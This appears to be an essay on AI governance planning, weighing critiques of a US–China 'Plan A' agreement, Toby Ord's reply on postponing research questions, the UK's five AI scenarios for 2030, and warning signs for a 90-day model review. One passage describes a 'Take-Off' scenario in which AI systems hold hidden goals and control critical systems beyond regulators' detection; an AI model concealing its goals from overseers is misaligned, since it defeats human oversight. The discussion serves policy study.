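Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't assume the political change the policy needs. He thinks the scenario confuses a shared interest with a bargain both sides would accept. Washington and Beijing may both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead. Beijing would welcome a deal that lets Chinese companies catch up, but Washington would reject it because it lets them do so.

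Friedman's most useful point for planners is that governments are good at particular tasks and have no general reserve of capacity to draw on once they are frightened enough. China can direct companies and build power stations quickly, but it is less suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. The United States has strong courts and private experts, but Congress, the states and the owners of data centres can all slow a president down. He thinks the paper gives each country the strengths of both.

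Zvi Mowshowitz defended the plan in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* by pointing out that politics can change suddenly. Few people in January 2020 expected the American government to close most public life and send out trillions of dollars within months. The example is a good answer to the objection that politicians would never agree to something so drastic. It also supports Friedman, because Congress passed extra unemployment benefits within weeks and many states' old computer systems then struggled to pay them. A crisis in 2029 might produce a treaty just as quickly, but enforcing it would still take inspectors and working equipment.

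A crisis might also produce a different policy. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that by 2028 frightened politicians might just take over the AI companies, since voters would understand that much more easily than a technical agreement with China.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, distrusts large plans and prefers that societies muddle through by trial and error. The authors replied that their plan allows much more trial and error than the present race does. It would give companies about ten extra years to study their systems, and publishing all AI research would let outsiders learn from it. This reply is fair for AI research but weaker for institutions, because the two governments would have to build the inspection system first and would have little practice running one. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions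 that each side can withdraw, which would give officials that practice.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan describes in detail how each country could destroy the other's computing power if the agreement broke down, but not how the two would settle an ordinary disagreement. In one episode, American regulators want to ban a Chinese company's new training method and Chinese regulators think it is fine. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi gives in. One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present, and invited critics to propose a better procedure. But a leader about to put the national economy at a rival's mercy would probably want to know the procedure before signing.

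Better information might not change how leaders behave either. In a discussion thread started by Tremlett (2026), one reader doubted that the story would persuade anyone who does ordinary politics all day. Tremlett guessed that politicians' staff would read it. That seems plausible, since Vice President JD Vance read the group's previous scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). John Jerome argued in the same thread that the people in charge can still explain away evidence of danger when it appears. His essay *What Plan A Cannot Verify* calls conduct, not technology, the plan's weakest link.

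According to Friedman, Plan A's authors individually give it a 3–15% chance of happening. They estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be badly damaged within ten years, or about 6% a year if the risk were constant. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the authors, thinks partial versions would still help, and the inspection technology might be useful for a much smaller agreement. This makes the parts of Plan A more worth pursuing than the odds for the whole plan suggest.

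### Leaving later questions for later

*Which questions can't we punt?*, another 2026 proposal, which shares some authors with the three paths, recommends that researchers study the early part of the transition first and put off planning for most of these long chains of events. AI will eventually multiply how much research people can do on AI strategy, so work done today on a distant problem may add almost nothing unless somebody needs the answer before then.

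The authors define the early period as ending a month or two after the world's capacity for this research reaches 100 times its present level. They guess that this will take about five years, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 15. Until then, they want people to ask which institutions will still matter, which will fall behind, and which checks on power will stop working once AI does much of society's work. They would postpone designing legal systems for living with superintelligence and making deals about who gets which galaxies. They would also postpone much of the work that assumes superintelligence will arrive in a world like ours, although they accept that some people's views about AI make that work reasonable.

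They still recommend a small amount of work on postponed questions, in case the help never comes. Toby Ord replied that this isn't enough, because uncertainty about future AI research is a reason to discount later questions rather than filter them out. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI-assisted researchers will do over 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that they will do none. Working on it today is then worth about half as much as it would be if no AI help were coming. If the question is more than twice as valuable as the alternatives, it is still the best one to work on.

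Ord also worked out what this implies for a whole field. He assumed that the value an extra researcher adds to a question is inversely proportional to the work already done on it. The effort on equally important questions should then be proportional to the chance that AI won't take them over. For example, if the chances that AI will take over three such questions are 0%, 50% and 90%, a field with 16 researchers should assign ten to the first, five to the second and one to the third.

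So the disagreement is mostly about how often the chance exceeds 90%. One of the proposal's authors thought it often might, and drew a comparison with people before the industrial revolution, who could have safely predicted that humanity would become far more able to think about space before anyone reached the moon. Ord thought such confidence was hard to justify, since the AI tools might stay inside one company, be much better at engineering than at strategy, or arrive too late to leave people time to discuss the answer.

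Some work also can't be sped up, even if AI does the thinking faster. AI might draft a good inspection treaty in an afternoon in 2031, but training inspectors and getting two militaries used to their visits could take years. For the 90-day review, it makes sense to start hiring staff now and postpone deciding how to examine a superintelligence.

### Five futures for Britain

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures so that officials can test policies against each of them. The scenarios vary in six factors, each scored from 1 to 5: what AI can do, who has access to the best models, how secure those models are, how widely people use them, how many workers they displace, and how well countries cooperate.

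Even with only the two extremes of each scale, six uncertainties produce 64 combinations. The first version of the scenarios had five uncertainties, and so 32 combinations. The authors removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts then voted for the five most varied and informative. Narrowing the set this way is a practical answer to the complaint that planners can't handle more than one future.

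Two of the scenarios have equally capable AI but different institutions around it. In "Slow Burn", legal, social and safety limits restrict what organisations let AI do, and the economy barely benefits. In "Open Frontier", freely available models have nearly caught up with the best private ones, people use AI much more, and attackers generally outpace defenders. Knowing only the abilities of the best model, nobody could predict which of these worlds Britain would be in.

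The 90-day review would probably work in "Slow Burn", but it could fail in other scenarios. In "Open Frontier", reports would come from developers in many countries, and an agency could not recall a model that people had already downloaded. In "Transformation Economy", Britain depends heavily on the United States, and an American company might leave Britain out of a launch rather than wait for a slow review. In "Take-Off", AI systems have hidden goals and control critical systems, and an agency that relied on one of them for advice might have no independent way to detect those goals.

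The scenarios have two gaps concerning institutional change. They generally assume that more capable AI will be used more, though they acknowledge that this might not happen. None of the five therefore resembles the silent path, in which AI is extremely capable but institutions have hardly changed. They also leave out anything the British government might do, so that officials can add their own policies. This is reasonable, but the six uncertainties don't include whether the government will still be able to carry out those policies. A department could add this as a seventh and ask who would carry out each policy if half the specialists had left.

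The British scenarios come without probabilities, so a planner can't put them directly into a calculation like the one above. They came out in June 2026, before METR's findings on Anthropic, and the two with slow progress probably look less likely now. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers another five scenarios, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, which a department could use to check whether the British set leaves out something important.

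### Signs to watch

A planner can revise an initial guess as evidence comes in. In the illustrative choice, with a 50% chance of change, either plan is worth 6 on average. Someone who knew in advance which world was coming could always pick the better plan and get 8. Following signs that were right three times out of four would be worth 7 on average.

| Sign | Institutions much as now | Government with better tools | Government left behind or dependent |
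|---|---|---|---|
| Time to review a model | Long, but releases are also far apart | Shorter than the time between releases | Longer than the time between releases, or very short because staff accept the AI's answer |
| Planted flaws that reviewers find | About as many as today | More, including some that the developer's model misses | Fewer, and hardly any that the developer's model misses |
| Whose AI the agency uses | Little use for important work | Several suppliers, and the agency tests them itself | One supplier, which the agency also regulates |
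| Consultation and sign-off | Same steps, same length | New steps that are faster and still include independent checks | Officials skip steps or sign without reading |
| Technical staff | Stable | Growing along with the use of AI | Shrinking while the use of AI grows |

The signs can conflict. In the United States in 2026, the last sign suggested dependence, but so many federal uses of AI had not yet reached the pilot stage that many offices probably worked much as before. The planted flaws would probably be the most useful sign to a planner, and they are the only one in the table that somebody would have to create.

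The speed-up inside AI companies is also worth tracking. If METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic rises from two times to four while government reviews take as long as before, the government is falling further behind, even if its own use of AI is growing.

People tend to explain away signs they don't like, so it helps to decide in advance what each one will mean. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested this for the dispute over Plan A. People on both sides would agree now on a list of triggers, such as unemployment above 25%, and take a slowdown much more seriously if enough of them occurred. Mowshowitz liked the idea but doubted that anyone would honour the agreement, because people have already carried on past many events they used to consider obvious warnings.

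An organisation can bind itself more easily than it can bind its opponents. For example, a funder that supports the 90-day review could write into the grant that half the money will go to independent evaluators if, in January 2028, the agency still takes longer to review a model than the developer takes to release the next one.
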